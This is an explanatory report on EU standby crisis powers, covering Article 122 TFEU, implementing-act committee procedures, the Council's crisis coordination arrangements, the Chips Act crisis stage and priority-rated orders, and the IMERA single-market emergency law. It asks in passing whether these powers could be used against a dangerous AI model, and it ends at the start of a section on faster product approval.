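# EU standby crisis powers over markets and technology, and whether they fit an AI emergency

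## How the EU takes emergency decisions, and what the pandemic showed was missing

Standby crisis powers are powers that lawmakers adopt in advance and that officials may use only once a defined crisis or danger has arisen. The European Union (EU) has written several of them into law since the COVID-19 pandemic began in 2020. The Chips Act of 2023 covers semiconductor shortages. The *Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act* (IMERA), adopted in 2024 and in application since 29 May 2026, covers crises that disrupt trade and movement inside the EU. Other rules cover online platforms and large cyber incidents. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, lets authorities restrict an AI system or model, withdraw it from the market or recall it from its users. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce such powers against developers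 of general-purpose AI models, which other companies use to build their products.

Of these laws, only the AI Act is specifically about AI. But officials might encounter an AI emergency as a cyber attack or a sudden shortage of chips, and they would then turn to whichever law seemed to fit. All of these laws rely on the same few institutions and much the same voting rules.

### Who decides what

The Commission proposes new laws and carries out many of the existing ones. The Council of the EU brings together ministers from the 27 national governments, and a different member state takes over its presidency every six months. Citizens elect the European Parliament, which makes laws jointly with the Council under the EU's *Provisions on the Institutions*, part of its basic treaty. Member states do much of the daily enforcement, such as sending inspectors from national authorities to pull faulty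 products off shelves.

The Union has only the powers its members gave it by treaty, which do not include national security. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security "the sole responsibility of each Member State" and lists it with territorial integrity and law and order among the state functions the Union must respect. Casolari (2023) describes this competence as exclusive. The EU's Court of Justice has accepted in principle that a state may depart from the treaties to protect its national security, according to *Safeguarding 'national security' in a public procurement context*, an article in the Common Market Law Review.

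A single event can concern both the single market and national security. Suppose a cyber attack stops the cranes in several ports. Goods stop moving, which is a single market matter, and IMERA's drafters had large cyber attacks in mind. But the attack is also an attack on a state, so the response, and whatever the intelligence services know, belong to the national government. The treaties let a government withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. An EU body judging whether a crisis is serious enough to activate a power may therefore lack the best evidence.

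### New laws, implementing acts and Article 122

The EU normally creates a new power by passing a law. Under Article 289 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Commission proposes the law, and Parliament and the Council must adopt it jointly. This process secures the broadest consent the EU system offers, but it is slow. IMERA, which is meant to help the EU react quickly to crises, took from 2022 to October 2024 to pass.

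An implementing act is a binding decision that applies a law already in force, without a new legislative procedure. The existing law, called the basic act, gives this power to the Commission or, in specific cases, to the Council. An implementing act is faster than new legislation, but it must stay within the basic act, and judges can annul one that does not. If Parliament believes that a Commission draft goes beyond the basic act, it can object. The Commission must then review the draft and explain what it intends to do, but it may keep the text unchanged.

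Article 122 allows the Council to act without relying on a new or existing law. The Council may decide on measures "appropriate to the economic situation", in particular when severe difficulties arise in the supply of certain products, notably energy (European Union, 2012). A second paragraph covers financial aid to a member state in trouble. *Regulating European Emergency Powers* (Arribas, 2024) lists the article as one of four emergency competences in the treaties. Two of the others concern sudden arrivals of migrants and state aid during a serious economic disturbance.

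Economic measures under Article 122 TFEU need only a Commission proposal and a Council vote, according to *Legal bases in Article 122 TFEU* (Mańko, 2025), a briefing for Parliament's research service. When the Council grants financial aid under the article, its president informs Parliament afterwards. *Article 122 TFEU as a Legal Basis for Energy Emergency Measures*, by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, adds that the Council can change the Commission's proposal only by unanimous vote, and that Article 122 measures generally pass much faster than ordinary laws. These measures also rank higher than implementing acts. Because they rest directly on the treaty, no court can strike them down for conflicting with an ordinary EU law.

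The article's scope is disputed. The Council's own lawyers argued in 2020 that it presupposes an emergency, and that measures under it must be temporary and economic in nature. A study by Chamon for Parliament's constitutional affairs committee urged caution about this reading because the paragraph on economic measures never mentions a crisis. An order to switch off a dangerous AI model is also not obviously an economic measure. Calleja, Rusche and Shipley (2024), in *EU Emergency*, would read the economic requirement broadly, to include non-economic measures with significant economic consequences. The order could probably qualify under that reading, but looks doubtful under a stricter one.

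The Council has used Article 122 often in recent years, first for pandemic recovery money and unemployment support, then for five regulations during the 2022 energy crisis. In 2025 it used the article again for SAFE, a scheme of defence loans for which the Commission had proposed €150 billion. Parliament had already asked for less use of Article 122 and more parliamentary control in a July 2023 resolution. According to the European Parliament's *Security Action for Europe (SAFE)*, its legal affairs committee considered the legal basis for SAFE wrong, and Parliament decided in August 2025 to sue the Council, while asking the judges to leave the scheme in effect until they ruled. The request reflects a difficulty for Parliament, since the money or the measure is usually needed by the time Parliament can object.

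Article 122 also has a practical limit. It gives the Council authority to act but contains no ready-made measure, so somebody has to write one during the crisis.

### Votes, committees and the urgent procedure

For most decisions the Council needs a qualified majority. The Council of the EU's *Qualified majority* defines this as votes in favour from at least 55% of member states (15 of 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population. At least four states must vote against a proposal to block it, so if only three do, it passes even when the other 24 fall short of the population threshold. An abstention counts as a vote against, so in a crisis a government that abstains while it waits for better information makes it harder for the Council to act.

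Governments also keep a check on the Commission's implementing acts, through committees. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011) contains the rules. Each committee consists of representatives of the member states, with a Commission official in the chair who has no vote. In the lighter, advisory procedure the Commission has to take the committee's opinion into account and may then decide as it likes. The examination procedure, which applies to weightier acts, binds it more tightly:

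- If a qualified majority supports the draft, the Commission must adopt it.
- If a qualified majority opposes the draft, the Commission must not adopt it. It can bring an amended version within two months, or within one month take the draft to an appeal committee, where the member states vote again.
- If neither side reaches a qualified majority, the Commission may usually go ahead. It may not if a simple majority of the states (14 of 27) is opposed, if the basic act rules it out, or if the draft concerns certain fields.

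One of those fields is the protection of human health or safety, which would presumably cover many measures against a dangerous technology. For those measures, a divided committee is enough to stop the Commission, at least until an appeal.

The committee normally gets 14 days' notice of a meeting. In justified cases, the chair can shorten the notice or ask for votes in writing. A member who stays silent in a written vote counts as having agreed, but any member can usually insist on a meeting instead. An appeal takes longer, since the appeal committee normally meets 14 days to six weeks after it receives the case.

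A variant for truly urgent cases lets the Commission act first and consult afterwards. Its implementing act applies immediately, without a prior vote, for up to six months unless the basic act sets a different limit. The Commission must put the act before the committee within 14 days, and must repeal it immediately if the committee delivers a negative opinion under the examination procedure. A safety measure that would ordinarily need a qualified majority in favour therefore stays in force unless a qualified majority votes against it.

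The Commission can use this route only if the basic act provides for it and there are "duly justified imperative grounds of urgency". Lawmakers therefore have to anticipate the need years ahead, when they write the law. None of these rules apply to implementing acts of the Council, on which the governments themselves vote.

### Coordination without orders

Long before the pandemic, the EU had a procedure for handling major crises at political level. The Council of the EU set up its first crisis coordination platform in 2006, after the terrorist attacks of the early 2000s in the United States, Madrid and London and the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004. In 2013 it replaced the platform with the Integrated Political Crisis Response (IPCR), and it later set out the arrangements in law in *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/1993* (2018).

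The Council presidency can activate the IPCR without a vote, after consulting the Commission, the EU's foreign policy chief and, where appropriate, the affected states. Any member state can ask it to do so. If a state invokes the solidarity clause, a treaty provision on mutual help after a terrorist attack or disaster, the presidency must activate the IPCR in full.

In the information-sharing mode, officials write joint reports on the situation and exchange material on a protected web platform. In full mode, the presidency also holds crisis meetings with the Commission, affected governments and outside experts, and the participants can draft proposals for the Council to decide on. A contact point is open day and night. According to the Council of the EU's *The integrated political crisis response (IPCR)*, the French presidency went straight to full mode three days after Russia's full-scale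 invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. One activation was indirectly related to AI. In April 2024, the Belgian presidency activated information sharing to deal with foreign interference in the European elections, after national leaders had called for cooperation against disinformation, including by means of AI.

The IPCR includes no power over companies. Its participants can agree that a factory should make more masks or that a developer should suspend a model, but they need some other law to compel either. The Council's decision makes this fairly clear, since it forbids the IPCR from replacing or duplicating existing EU mechanisms.

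### The spring of 2020

The Croatian presidency moved the IPCR to full mode for COVID-19 on 2 March 2020. That spring some governments banned exports of protective equipment, even to other member states, and many closed their borders. These measures severely disrupted the single market even though the EU's crisis meetings were running.

In IMERA's opening recitals, the numbered paragraphs that give the reasons for the law, EU lawmakers describe what went wrong during the pandemic. They write that the Council could exchange information through the IPCR, while member states acted on their own in other matters. The Commission's actions came "several weeks" late because nobody had made Union-wide contingency plans and it was unclear which national authority the Commission should contact for a quick solution. Some national barriers were unjustified, and the lack of coordination made shortages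 worse. Travel restrictions hit cross-border workers at a time when many industries depended on them. Nobody had a good overview of how much protective equipment European factories could produce.

Business associations complained that companies could not find out which restrictions applied. A haulier who wanted to cross four countries had to ask in each one, perhaps in a language nobody at the firm spoke, and ask again when the rules changed.

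The preamble is meant to justify the law and should be read with that in mind. It names no country and gives no figures for the shortages. The Commission, which proposed the law, also had an interest in showing that its existing tools were too weak. Still, the lawmakers credit the ordinary rules of the single market, in Recital 6, with ruling out unjustified national restrictions and helping the economy to recover. The problems came in the first weeks, before anyone could make those rules work.

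Some of the remedies are simple administrative measures. IMERA requires an inventory of the competent authorities in every member state and a central liaison office in each. Other remedies restrict governments directly. During an emergency, member states may not ban trade within the EU in goods needed for the crisis response, according to the summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

### The standby instrument

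A liaison office can be permanent, but most legislators would grant a power to demand production figures from private companies, or to ban a product, only for the duration of a crisis. They can do this through a standby instrument, a legal power that lawmakers adopt in advance and officials can use only after a defined trigger or finding. Before IMERA, the Council had already created two permanent frameworks of this kind under Article 122, one in 2016 for emergency support inside the Union and one in 2022 for medical supplies. Calleja and colleagues, whom Mańko quotes, describe the powers in such frameworks as "triggered only when certain conditions materialize".

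When Parliament and the Council adopt the instrument as an ordinary law, Parliament helps decide its terms before the crisis, which addresses much of its complaint about Article 122. But lawmakers have to write the law without knowing what kind of crisis will come next. IMERA's drafters admitted this and wrote a broad law for that reason. A narrower trigger is easier to control, but the next emergency may not fit it.

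The instruments differ in who can trigger them, what they allow, and how fast they work. A Council vote needs 15 governments, whereas a Commission official or a national inspector may be able to act alone. The instruments' powers can range from requesting information to compelling a recall. Their speed depends not only on the vote but on the whole period from when somebody first notices the danger until a company has done what the order requires.

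## The Chips Act of 2023 and its crisis stage

The Chips Act contains a standby instrument for one kind of emergency, a shortage of semiconductors, the chips inside almost every electronic device. Lawmakers wrote it with a recent shortage in mind. From early 2020, COVID-19 closed chip factories, kept workers at home and delayed shipping. German car output in 2021 fell to a level last seen in 1975, 34% below that of 2019, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment Report* (2026), which includes an evaluation of the Chips Act. The shortage also affected medical equipment, renewable energy and defence. Chipmakers could not quickly make more because their plants ran at 95–100% of capacity for several quarters and a new plant takes around three years to build, according to *Analysis of the EU Chips Act* by the Berlin think tank SNV. Companies based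 in the EU accounted for about 9% of world chip production in 2021, while Europe made up about 20% of the market for chip use.

Much of the Chips Act deals with research money and new factories. Its fourth chapter, on monitoring and crisis response, lets the Commission give orders to some chip makers once the Council has activated the crisis stage.

### From early warning to activation

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1781* (2023), the official text of the European Union's Chips Act, sets out a procedure that starts long before any crisis. The Commission maps the sector to find out which products and infrastructure depend on chips, which industries buy them and where Europe relies on foreign suppliers. It works mainly from public and commercial data, and may send companies voluntary questions if those data are insufficient. From the map it develops a list of early-warning indicators, which it must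 review at least every two years. Indicators suggested in the recitals include unusually long delivery times, sudden price rises, accidents and export restrictions. Member states identify the companies whose reliable functioning is essential to supply, and report major events that might disrupt those companies.

A national authority that becomes aware of a risk of serious disruption must alert the Commission without undue delay. The Commission may also learn of the risk from its own indicators or from partners abroad. In either case, it must call an extraordinary meeting of the European Semiconductor Board, which is made up of representatives of all the member states and chaired by a Commission official. The Board discusses how severe the disruption is, whether activating the crisis stage may be necessary and whether member states should buy chips together as a precaution. Meanwhile, the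 Commission consults other countries and asks national authorities how well prepared their most important chip companies are.

If a crisis seems possible, the Commission assesses whether the facts meet the legal test. It must also consider how the crisis stage might help or harm the chip industry and the sectors that need its products. If the assessment provides "concrete and reliable evidence", the Commission may propose that the Council activate the crisis stage, after consulting the Board. The Council decides by qualified majority, through an implementing act that can last up to 12 months. It may prolong the crisis stage or end it early, again on a proposal from the Commission. All emergency measures lapse as soon as the crisis stage ends.

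Parliament has no vote in this process, although it has an observer on the Board and receives a report at least every three months during a crisis. The Act sets no fixed deadline between the first alert and the Council's vote. It requires the Commission and the national authorities to avoid undue delay in the early steps, but not in the assessment or the vote.

### What counts as a semiconductor crisis

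Article 23 of the regulation contains a test with two parts, and a crisis exists only if the facts meet both:

- Serious disruptions in the supply chain, or serious obstacles to trade in semiconductors within the EU, cause significant shortages of semiconductors, intermediate products or materials.
- The shortages prevent the supply, repair or maintenance of essential products that critical sectors use, to the point of seriously harming how those sectors function.

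An annex lists 13 critical sectors: defence, security, public administration, health, food, drinking water, waste water, energy, transport, space, digital infrastructure, banking and financial market infrastructure. The list includes transport but not car manufacturing, so idle car factories, the most visible damage of 2021, would probably not have been enough to activate the crisis stage. The Commission would have needed evidence that, for example, hospitals could no longer obtain or repair essential equipment.

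The Council has never activated the crisis stage. The European Commission reports that some disruptions since 2023 did not qualify, in part because they involved sectors outside the annex. The law firm Freshfields points out in *When Chips Run Short* (2026) that the test relies on terms the law never defines, such as "serious disruptions" and "essential products", which leaves the Commission wide room for interpretation. The firm considers the evidence requirement a meaningful safeguard, since suspicion alone does not satisfy it.

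But that evidence is hard to collect. The Commission can compel companies to answer questions only after the Council has activated the crisis stage, yet it needs solid evidence to propose activation. Until then it depends on data that companies volunteer, which has not been much. According to the Commission's evaluation, stakeholders have made little use of an alert system set up in 2023, and several member states have not supplied complete lists of their key companies. National authorities reported that companies were reluctant to take part because they did not know what the data was for. In November 2025 the Commission rehearsed a chip shortage with officials from all 27 member states and concluded that decision-makers need a mandate to collect precise data even before a crisis. The real shortage at the chip maker Nexperia had exposed the same gap that autumn.

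### Information requests and common purchasing

Once the crisis stage is active, the Commission may demand information, issue priority-rated orders and buy chips on behalf of governments. It may use each of these emergency measures only as far as necessary and proportionate.

A compulsory information request can go to any company in the semiconductor supply chain that is established in the EU. It may cover what the company can produce, in what quantities, and what is holding production up. EU lawmakers intended this to include details such as current stocks, delivery times and the output expected from each European plant over the next three months, as well as figures from plants abroad that the company runs or buys from. The Commission sets the deadline. A company that deliberately or through gross negligence answers late, or gives incomplete or misleading information, risks a fine of up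 to €300,000, or €50,000 if it is small or medium-sized. For a large chip maker, €300,000 is a minor expense. Governments can keep information out of these requests if disclosing it would harm their national security.

Common purchasing requires at least two member states to ask the Commission to buy chips or materials for them. If it agrees, it drafts an agreement with the participating states, negotiates with suppliers and signs the contracts. It may also pay a company to develop or expand production in return for first claim on the output. Freshfields compares the mechanism to the joint purchase of COVID-19 vaccines, in which governments pooled their buying power instead of outbidding one another. SNV doubts the comparison because a vaccine is the same product for everybody, whereas a modern car contains around a thousand chips that differ even between models from one manufacturer. Governments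 would first have to find a chip that several of their hospitals or power companies use.

In June 2026 the Commission believed that information requests were ready for use. Common purchasing was legally available, but officials were still working out who inside the Commission would do what.

### Priority-rated orders

The strongest measure is the priority-rated order, which requires a company to make certain chips or inputs ahead of its other contracts. The Commission can give such an order only to certain companies. Companies can refuse a comparable request under IMERA, the wider single market emergency law.

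The Commission can impose priority-rated orders mainly on plants that hold one of two special EU statuses. An integrated production facility makes chips, or equipment for making them, and may combine several stages of production, while an open EU foundry offers at least part of its capacity to other companies. To qualify, a plant must be new or substantially upgraded and bring an innovation that Europe does not yet have. In return for the duty to take these orders, it gets faster permits and preferential access to publicly funded test production lines. A plant that loses its status for breaking the conditions loses these advantages but must keep accepting priority-rated orders for as long as the status would have lasted.

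The duty also applies to other chip companies that accepted it as a condition of public support. When they received German aid, for example, GlobalFoundries and X-FAB agreed to prioritise EU orders in a supply crisis, according to eeNews Europe's *EU backs German chip fabs with €623m state aid*. A company in the EU that receives a similar order from a foreign government must inform the Commission. If the foreign order would significantly affect critical sectors, the Commission can impose its own order, even on a company that never accepted the duty.

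Only users of chips in critical sectors, and companies that supply those sectors, can benefit. They must also have taken suitable precautions that proved insufficient. A manufacturer that never held any stock might therefore not qualify.

A priority-rated order is a last resort. Before issuing one, the Commission must consult the Board and hear the company on whether the order is feasible. Its decision sets a deadline and, where applicable, the product and quantity. The order must be placed at a "fair and reasonable price", which the recitals suggest basing on average market prices over recent years. It takes precedence over all the company's other performance obligations under private or public law. Customers whose deliveries slip cannot claim damages if the breach was necessary to fill the order. This exemption does not cover liability for defective products.

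The Commission may not issue the order if the plant lacks the technical ability or capacity to fill it, even with priority treatment, or if the order would place an unreasonable economic burden on the company and cause it particular hardship. If a company fails to comply with a valid order, intentionally or through gross negligence, the Commission can impose a penalty of up to 1.5% of its daily turnover for each working day, or 0.5% for small and medium-sized companies. The Commission must first give the company at least 14 days to respond to its preliminary findings, and the Court of Justice can cancel the penalty or change its amount.

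As of June 2026, the European Commission could not have used this power even in a severe crisis, because it had not adopted the implementing act that must lay down the practical arrangements. It also expected the plants subject to such orders to operate only from 2028.

### An invented example

The following case is invented, but its plant is about the size of ESMC, a factory under construction in Dresden. DQ India's *Milestone in strengthening Europe's semiconductor manufacturing capacity under Chips Act reached* puts ESMC's expected output at 480,000 wafers a year by 2029, or 40,000 a month. A wafer is the silicon disc on which a plant makes chips before cutting them apart.

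Suppose the crisis stage is active and a manufacturer of hospital ventilators needs 3 million control chips. It has used up its reserves and found no other supplier. The chip plant already makes this type and gets 1,500 good chips from each wafer, so the order takes 2,000 wafers, or 5% of a month's production. At the hearing, the plant's managers object that other customers have booked all their capacity. That is not a valid ground for refusal, because the plant could fill the order by putting it ahead of the others. The Commission orders the chips at €3 each, €9 million in total, for delivery in six months.

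The plant makes room by postponing a car parts company's order for 2,000 wafers, and the company has to accept the delay without compensation. If the plant also postponed another customer's work without needing to, that customer could still sue.

If the managers refuse, the company, with a turnover of €6 million a day, would face a penalty of up to €90,000 per working day, or €5.4 million after 60 working days. A large customer desperate to keep its place in the queue could afford to cover that. Most companies would probably comply anyway, since they would receive a fair price and protection from claims, but the penalty alone would not force a determined company to comply.

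### The dispute over compulsion

The Commission originally asked for more power. Its draft of February 2022, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)46*, would have let the Commission activate the crisis stage itself, using the fast procedure in urgent cases. Significant harm to any "important economic sector" would have been enough, so the car industry's troubles might well have counted. A company that received a priority-rated order could have asked for a review on grounds of capacity or hardship, but would have had no right to a hearing beforehand.

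Industry critics of the draft argued that companies themselves are mainly responsible for resolving a shortage, and that public crisis management must not undermine free trade. SNV's objections were more practical. Making a chip takes four to six months and more than a thousand steps, and nobody can speed this up. A chip design is tied to the manufacturing process of a particular plant, and adapting it to another can take many quarters. Plants that are already full would have to delay other customers. A plant may also depend on a separate company to package its chips, or lack a chemical that a priority-rated order would not supply. SNV concluded that such orders would not secure supply, and that governments should instead push the industries that use chips to hold larger stocks and find more than one supplier.

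Lawmakers kept the compulsory orders but restricted them. They gave the activation decision to the Council because it was sensitive and could affect private companies. They also narrowed the definition of a crisis, added the prior hearing and limited the benefit of the orders to buyers who had taken precautions. This last limit partly addresses SNV's concern about stocks, since a buyer who does nothing to prepare cannot count on an order.

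The Commission defended the power in its *Guidance on the application for an undertaking to obtain the status* (2024). It argued that the EU had no other way to direct scarce chips to particularly vulnerable critical sectors, and that the strict conditions would keep orders necessary and proportionate.

SNV and the Commission were partly judging the orders by different standards. SNV asked whether they would relieve a shortage. They clearly would not, because a plant at full capacity can make chips for a hospital supplier only by making fewer for someone else. The Commission wanted to use the orders to decide who goes without. An order could do that if the plant already makes the right chip and the shortage lasts longer than it takes to produce the chips. The shortage that began in 2020 lasted more than two years, so a six-month wait would not have made an order pointless. But these conditions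 will often not be met. The Commission now accepts that priority-rated orders and common purchasing may both be ineffective in some crises.

### Europe's lack of advanced chips

Even a perfectly enforced order cannot make a plant produce a chip that is beyond its technology. The industry labels generations of manufacturing processes in nanometres, with smaller numbers for more advanced ones. The most powerful AI chips are made with processes of around 5 nanometres or less. According to Freshfields, the EU makes less than 10% of the world's chips and depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced ones.

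The plants with a special EU status will not change this. The European Commission's *Open EU Foundry status granted to innovative chiplet facility* (2026) lists five as of March 2026. ESMC, a joint venture led by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, will use 28/22 and 16/12 nanometre processes (European Commission, 2024). The ams OSRAM plant in Austria is planned for 180 nanometres. Infineon in Dresden and STMicroelectronics in Catania specialise in other types of chip, such as power chips. The fifth plant, Silicon Box in Novara, will assemble small chips made by other companies into larger units, including for AI.

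Intel had planned a far more advanced factory in Magdeburg, using a 1.5-nanometre process, and Germany had offered €10 billion in subsidies. It cancelled the project in July 2025, after heavy losses and without enough committed customers. The market research firm IDC, cited in the Commission's evaluation, forecasts that EU chip capacity will grow by more than 38% by 2030. Because other regions are expanding at a similar pace, Europe's share would stay at about 8%, mostly in older technology.

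Freshfields considers what would happen if a war, an export blockade or a natural disaster stopped the producer of around 90% of the world's advanced chips. The shortage could arguably meet both parts of the legal test, and the Council could activate the crisis stage. The Commission could then ask European companies what they had in stock and try to buy the remaining chips on the world market. But it could not order a European plant to make the missing AI chips, since the law forbids orders that a plant is technically unable to fill.

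## The single market emergency law, from the 2022 proposal to its application in 2026

The Chips Act covers only one kind of product. In September 2022, seven months after presenting it, the Commission proposed the Single Market Emergency Instrument, a standby law for crises in the rest of the single market. The law got its present name, IMERA, in February 2024 at Parliament's suggestion, according to *Internal Market Emergency* (Moberg, 2025). During the negotiations, lawmakers removed the Commission's strongest proposed powers over companies but kept strict limits on what governments may do.

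### The proposal of September 2022

The Commission argued that the EU had rules for the everyday running of the single market but no general rules for a crisis. It cited the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Moberg finds this explanation incomplete, because the main threat to the single market came from governments' own uncoordinated responses, such as export bans.

The draft, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)459*, had the same two crisis levels as the final law. Vigilance mode was for a threat that might become an emergency within six months. Emergency mode was for a crisis that severely disrupted free movement or essential supply chains. The Council would have activated emergency mode, but the Commission could have activated vigilance mode itself, checked only by a committee of national representatives.

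In an emergency, the Commission could have invited a company to put certain orders ahead of its other work. If the company declined, the Commission would have assessed whether the order was necessary and heard the company and anyone else affected. In exceptional circumstances, it could then have issued a priority-rated order, a binding decision requiring the company to accept or explain why it could not. The company would have had ten days to give its reasons, such as a lack of capacity or particular hardship, and the Commission could have published them.

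Somssich (2025), in *How resilient will the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act be?*, describes these provisions as allowing the Commission to instruct companies without their consent. This slightly overstates the text, because a company with serious reasons could still have refused. But preferring its existing customers would probably not have been a valid reason, and the company would have had to defend its refusal during a crisis, perhaps in public. The Commission could have fined it up to €200,000 for failing to explain its refusal. A company that accepted an order and then deliberately ignored it risked a penalty of up to 1% of its average daily turnover for each working day.

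The Commission also wanted to compel companies to disclose their stocks and production capacity, again with fines of up to €200,000.

The proposal would also have limited national governments' freedom to act. The Commission could have set each state a target for its reserves of important goods and, in exceptional cases, ordered a state that fell far short to build up its reserve by a deadline. Governments would have had to notify the Commission of planned restrictions on free movement and normally wait ten days before adopting them. If a restriction clearly broke EU law, the Commission could have ordered the government to drop or repeal it.

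Somssich reports that the proposal drew sharp criticism and counts the orders without consent among its most problematic parts. Judging by the changes that followed, both companies and national governments got much of what they would have wanted.

### What the legislators changed

The table compares the main points of the proposal with the text that Parliament and the Council finally adopted.

| Subject | Commission proposal, 2022 | Law as adopted, 2024 |
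|---|---|---|
| Activation of vigilance mode | By the Commission | By the Council, on a Commission proposal |
| List of goods and services needed in an emergency | By the Commission | By the Council, on a Commission proposal |
| Priority for certain orders | Company must accept or give serious reasons | Company may refuse without giving reasons |
| Maximum fine for accepting and then not delivering | 1% of daily turnover per working day, up to 1% of annual turnover | €100,000 in total (€25,000 for small and medium-sized companies) |
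| Maximum fine for ignoring a compulsory information request | €200,000 | No fine |
| Reserves of important goods | Commission could set targets and, in exceptional cases, enforce them | No such power |
| National restrictions on free movement | Commission could order their repeal | No special power to order repeal |

The chip company from the earlier example has a turnover of €6 million a day. Under the proposal, it would have risked a fine of €60,000 for each working day on which it broke its promise, or €3.6 million after 60 working days. Under IMERA, a company of that size risks a fine of €100,000 in total.

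Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a crisis. The draft defined a crisis as an exceptional and sudden event on an extraordinary scale. The final definition adds that the event must affect the single market. In return, lawmakers strengthened some of the preparatory work. The Commission must now run stress tests and invite an observer from Parliament to the advisory board, both of which were optional in the draft.

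### From everyday preparation to an emergency

IMERA has three levels, and the lowest applies all the time. The Brussels Times' *New EU law tackling supply chain shocks enters into force* (2026) calls this level "contingency mode", in which officials watch for early warnings and hold exercises. Each state's central liaison office must alert the Commission and the other states to significant incidents without undue delay. The office considers how many companies an incident affects, how long it may last, how far it reaches across borders and whether other goods could replace those in short supply.

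The liaison offices supply information to the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Board. The Board has one representative from each member state and one from the Commission, who chairs it, and meets at least three times a year. It advises the Commission on whether the conditions for a higher level exist. The Commission must take "the utmost account" of the Board's opinions but does not have to follow them.

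The law defines a crisis as an "exceptional, unexpected and sudden" event, natural or man-made, "of extraordinary nature and scale". It may start inside or outside the EU. It must also have, or be capable of having, a severe negative impact on the single market, and disrupt either free movement or supply chains. The Council of the EU's *The EU's single market emergency instrument* lists natural disasters, public health crises, economic shocks and security concerns as possible causes. But a shortage that builds up over several years would be hard to describe as sudden, however much damage it did.

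Vigilance mode is for the threat of a crisis that could become an internal market emergency within six months. Under Article 14, the Commission considers the Board's opinion and makes a proposal, and the Council may then activate the mode for up to six months. Both must consider how soon the threat might escalate, which companies and areas it would affect, and what it would do to supplies of critical goods and services. The Council's decision must list those goods and services and justify the planned measures.

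The measures are mild. National authorities monitor the listed supply chains and the movement of the people who work in them. Where possible, they keep a confidential register of the companies involved. They may ask these companies about stocks, staff, suppliers and bottlenecks, but answering is voluntary.

Emergency mode is for a crisis that has a significant negative impact on the single market and severely disrupts free movement. A severe disruption of supply chains can also qualify, but only if governments have responded with divergent national measures or are likely to. Article 17 also requires the Commission and the Council to have "concrete and reliable evidence" of an obstacle to free movement that affects at least one vital area of society or the economy. If supply chains are disrupted, they must also check whether other goods, services or workers could replace what is missing.

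Article 17 also lists indicators for them to consider, none of which is decisive on its own. Some concern the damage, such as the number of people who depend on the affected sector and the impact on public safety. Others concern the response so far, including how many alerts the liaison offices have sent, whether the Council has activated its political crisis arrangements and whether companies have failed to solve the problem voluntarily.

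These tests measure harm to the market. If forest fires burned across southern Europe for weeks and killed hundreds of people, but lorries kept running and shops stayed stocked, the disaster would not be an internal market emergency. If demand for filter masks then soared, four governments banned mask exports and two of them stopped foreign lorries at the border, the Commission would have a good case for emergency mode, even with the same number of deaths. A dangerous technology that hurt people without disrupting trade, movement or supply chains would not meet the tests either.

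Under Article 18, the Commission considers the Board's opinion and proposes activating emergency mode, and the Council decides by qualified majority. The Council can activate emergency mode without having used vigilance mode first. The first activation lasts up to six months, and the Council can extend it by up to six months at a time, as often as the crisis requires. The Council cannot act without a Commission proposal, and it does not have to activate the mode even if the conditions are met.

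Where the crisis calls for it, the Council also adopts a list of crisis-relevant goods and services, those essential for responding to the crisis. It can amend the list later, again only if the Commission proposes it. The Council usually needs unanimity to change a Commission proposal, but Bellenghi, a legal scholar whom Moberg cites, considers it uncertain whether that rule applies here. If it does, a single government could prevent the others from adding an important product that the Commission left off its draft list.

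### The second activation

Once the Council activates emergency mode, the limits on governments apply automatically. Most of the measures involving companies also require the Council to adopt a list of goods and services. Under Article 26, the Commission may use information requests, faster product approval and priority-rated requests only for items on that list, and it must specify which items each measure covers. If the Council lists only masks, for example, the Commission cannot use these measures for water pumps.

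According to the recitals, the Commission should also give companies a reasonable time to find a voluntary solution before it activates a measure. Its implementing acts normally have to go through the examination procedure. The Commission may use the urgent procedure instead for information requests and product approval, but not for priority-rated requests. All of these measures lapse when emergency mode ends.

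### Limits on national restrictions

Article 21 contains the law's firmest rules. During an emergency, governments may not respond with measures that have no time limit. They may not ban exports of crisis-relevant goods and services to other member states, or stop such goods from crossing their territory. They also may not restrict other exports if this disrupts the supply of crisis-relevant goods or worsens shortages. In the forest fire example, the four governments would have to lift their export bans on masks once the Council had put masks on the list.

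A government also may not stop EU citizens and others with free movement rights from returning to their home country, or discriminate between them by nationality. If it lets its own residents travel to work or for urgent family reasons, it must allow the same travel from other member states. It must also admit people who make crisis-relevant goods or provide crisis-relevant services, together with the equipment of service providers and rescue workers. The Commission can supply standard forms or digital tools to help border officials identify them.

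Governments may still impose restrictions that Article 21 does not prohibit, provided they comply with the rest of EU law. They must justify these restrictions, keep them proportionate and remove them as soon as they are no longer necessary. They must also inform the Commission and the other member states of new limits on the movement of people if no other EU law already requires this. A contact point in each country explains the rules to travellers and companies.

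IMERA sets no fines for governments that break these rules. The Commission would have to use the ordinary infringement procedure, which can go as far as the Court of Justice. An export ban could do much of its damage before the Court ruled. The proposal's special power to order repeal might have worked faster.

### Questions that companies may decline to answer

Article 27 allows the Commission to request information from companies only during a severe shortage of crisis-relevant goods or services, or when one is imminent. The Commission must first have tried other sources, and the information must be strictly necessary for deciding whether certain other measures, such as faster product approval or joint purchasing, would help. It begins by inviting companies to answer voluntarily within a set time.

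If the answers do not arrive or are insufficient, the Commission can adopt an implementing act and send each company an individual decision. The company must then provide the information or explain why it cannot. It has up to 20 working days and may ask once for more time, and the Commission must reply to that request within one working day. A company may refuse if answering could significantly disrupt its operations. The recitals give other possible reasons, such as a confidentiality clause in a contract under foreign law or a risk to national security. The Commission must keep the refusal and its reasons confidential.

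IMERA requires companies to respond to the decision but, unlike the Chips Act, sets no fine for those that don't. A company might still respond to avoid seeming unhelpful during a disaster.

As under the Chips Act, the Commission may ask only about production capacity, stocks, expected output and disruptions to supply. It can use this power to find out how many masks a factory could make by August, but not to ask a company how its product works or whether it is safe.

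Under the recitals, if another EU law lets the Commission request information for the same purpose, only IMERA's rules should apply once emergency mode is active. In theory, the Commission could thus have to use this weaker power instead of a stronger one, depending on how strictly the courts interpreted "the same purpose".

### Faster approval of products

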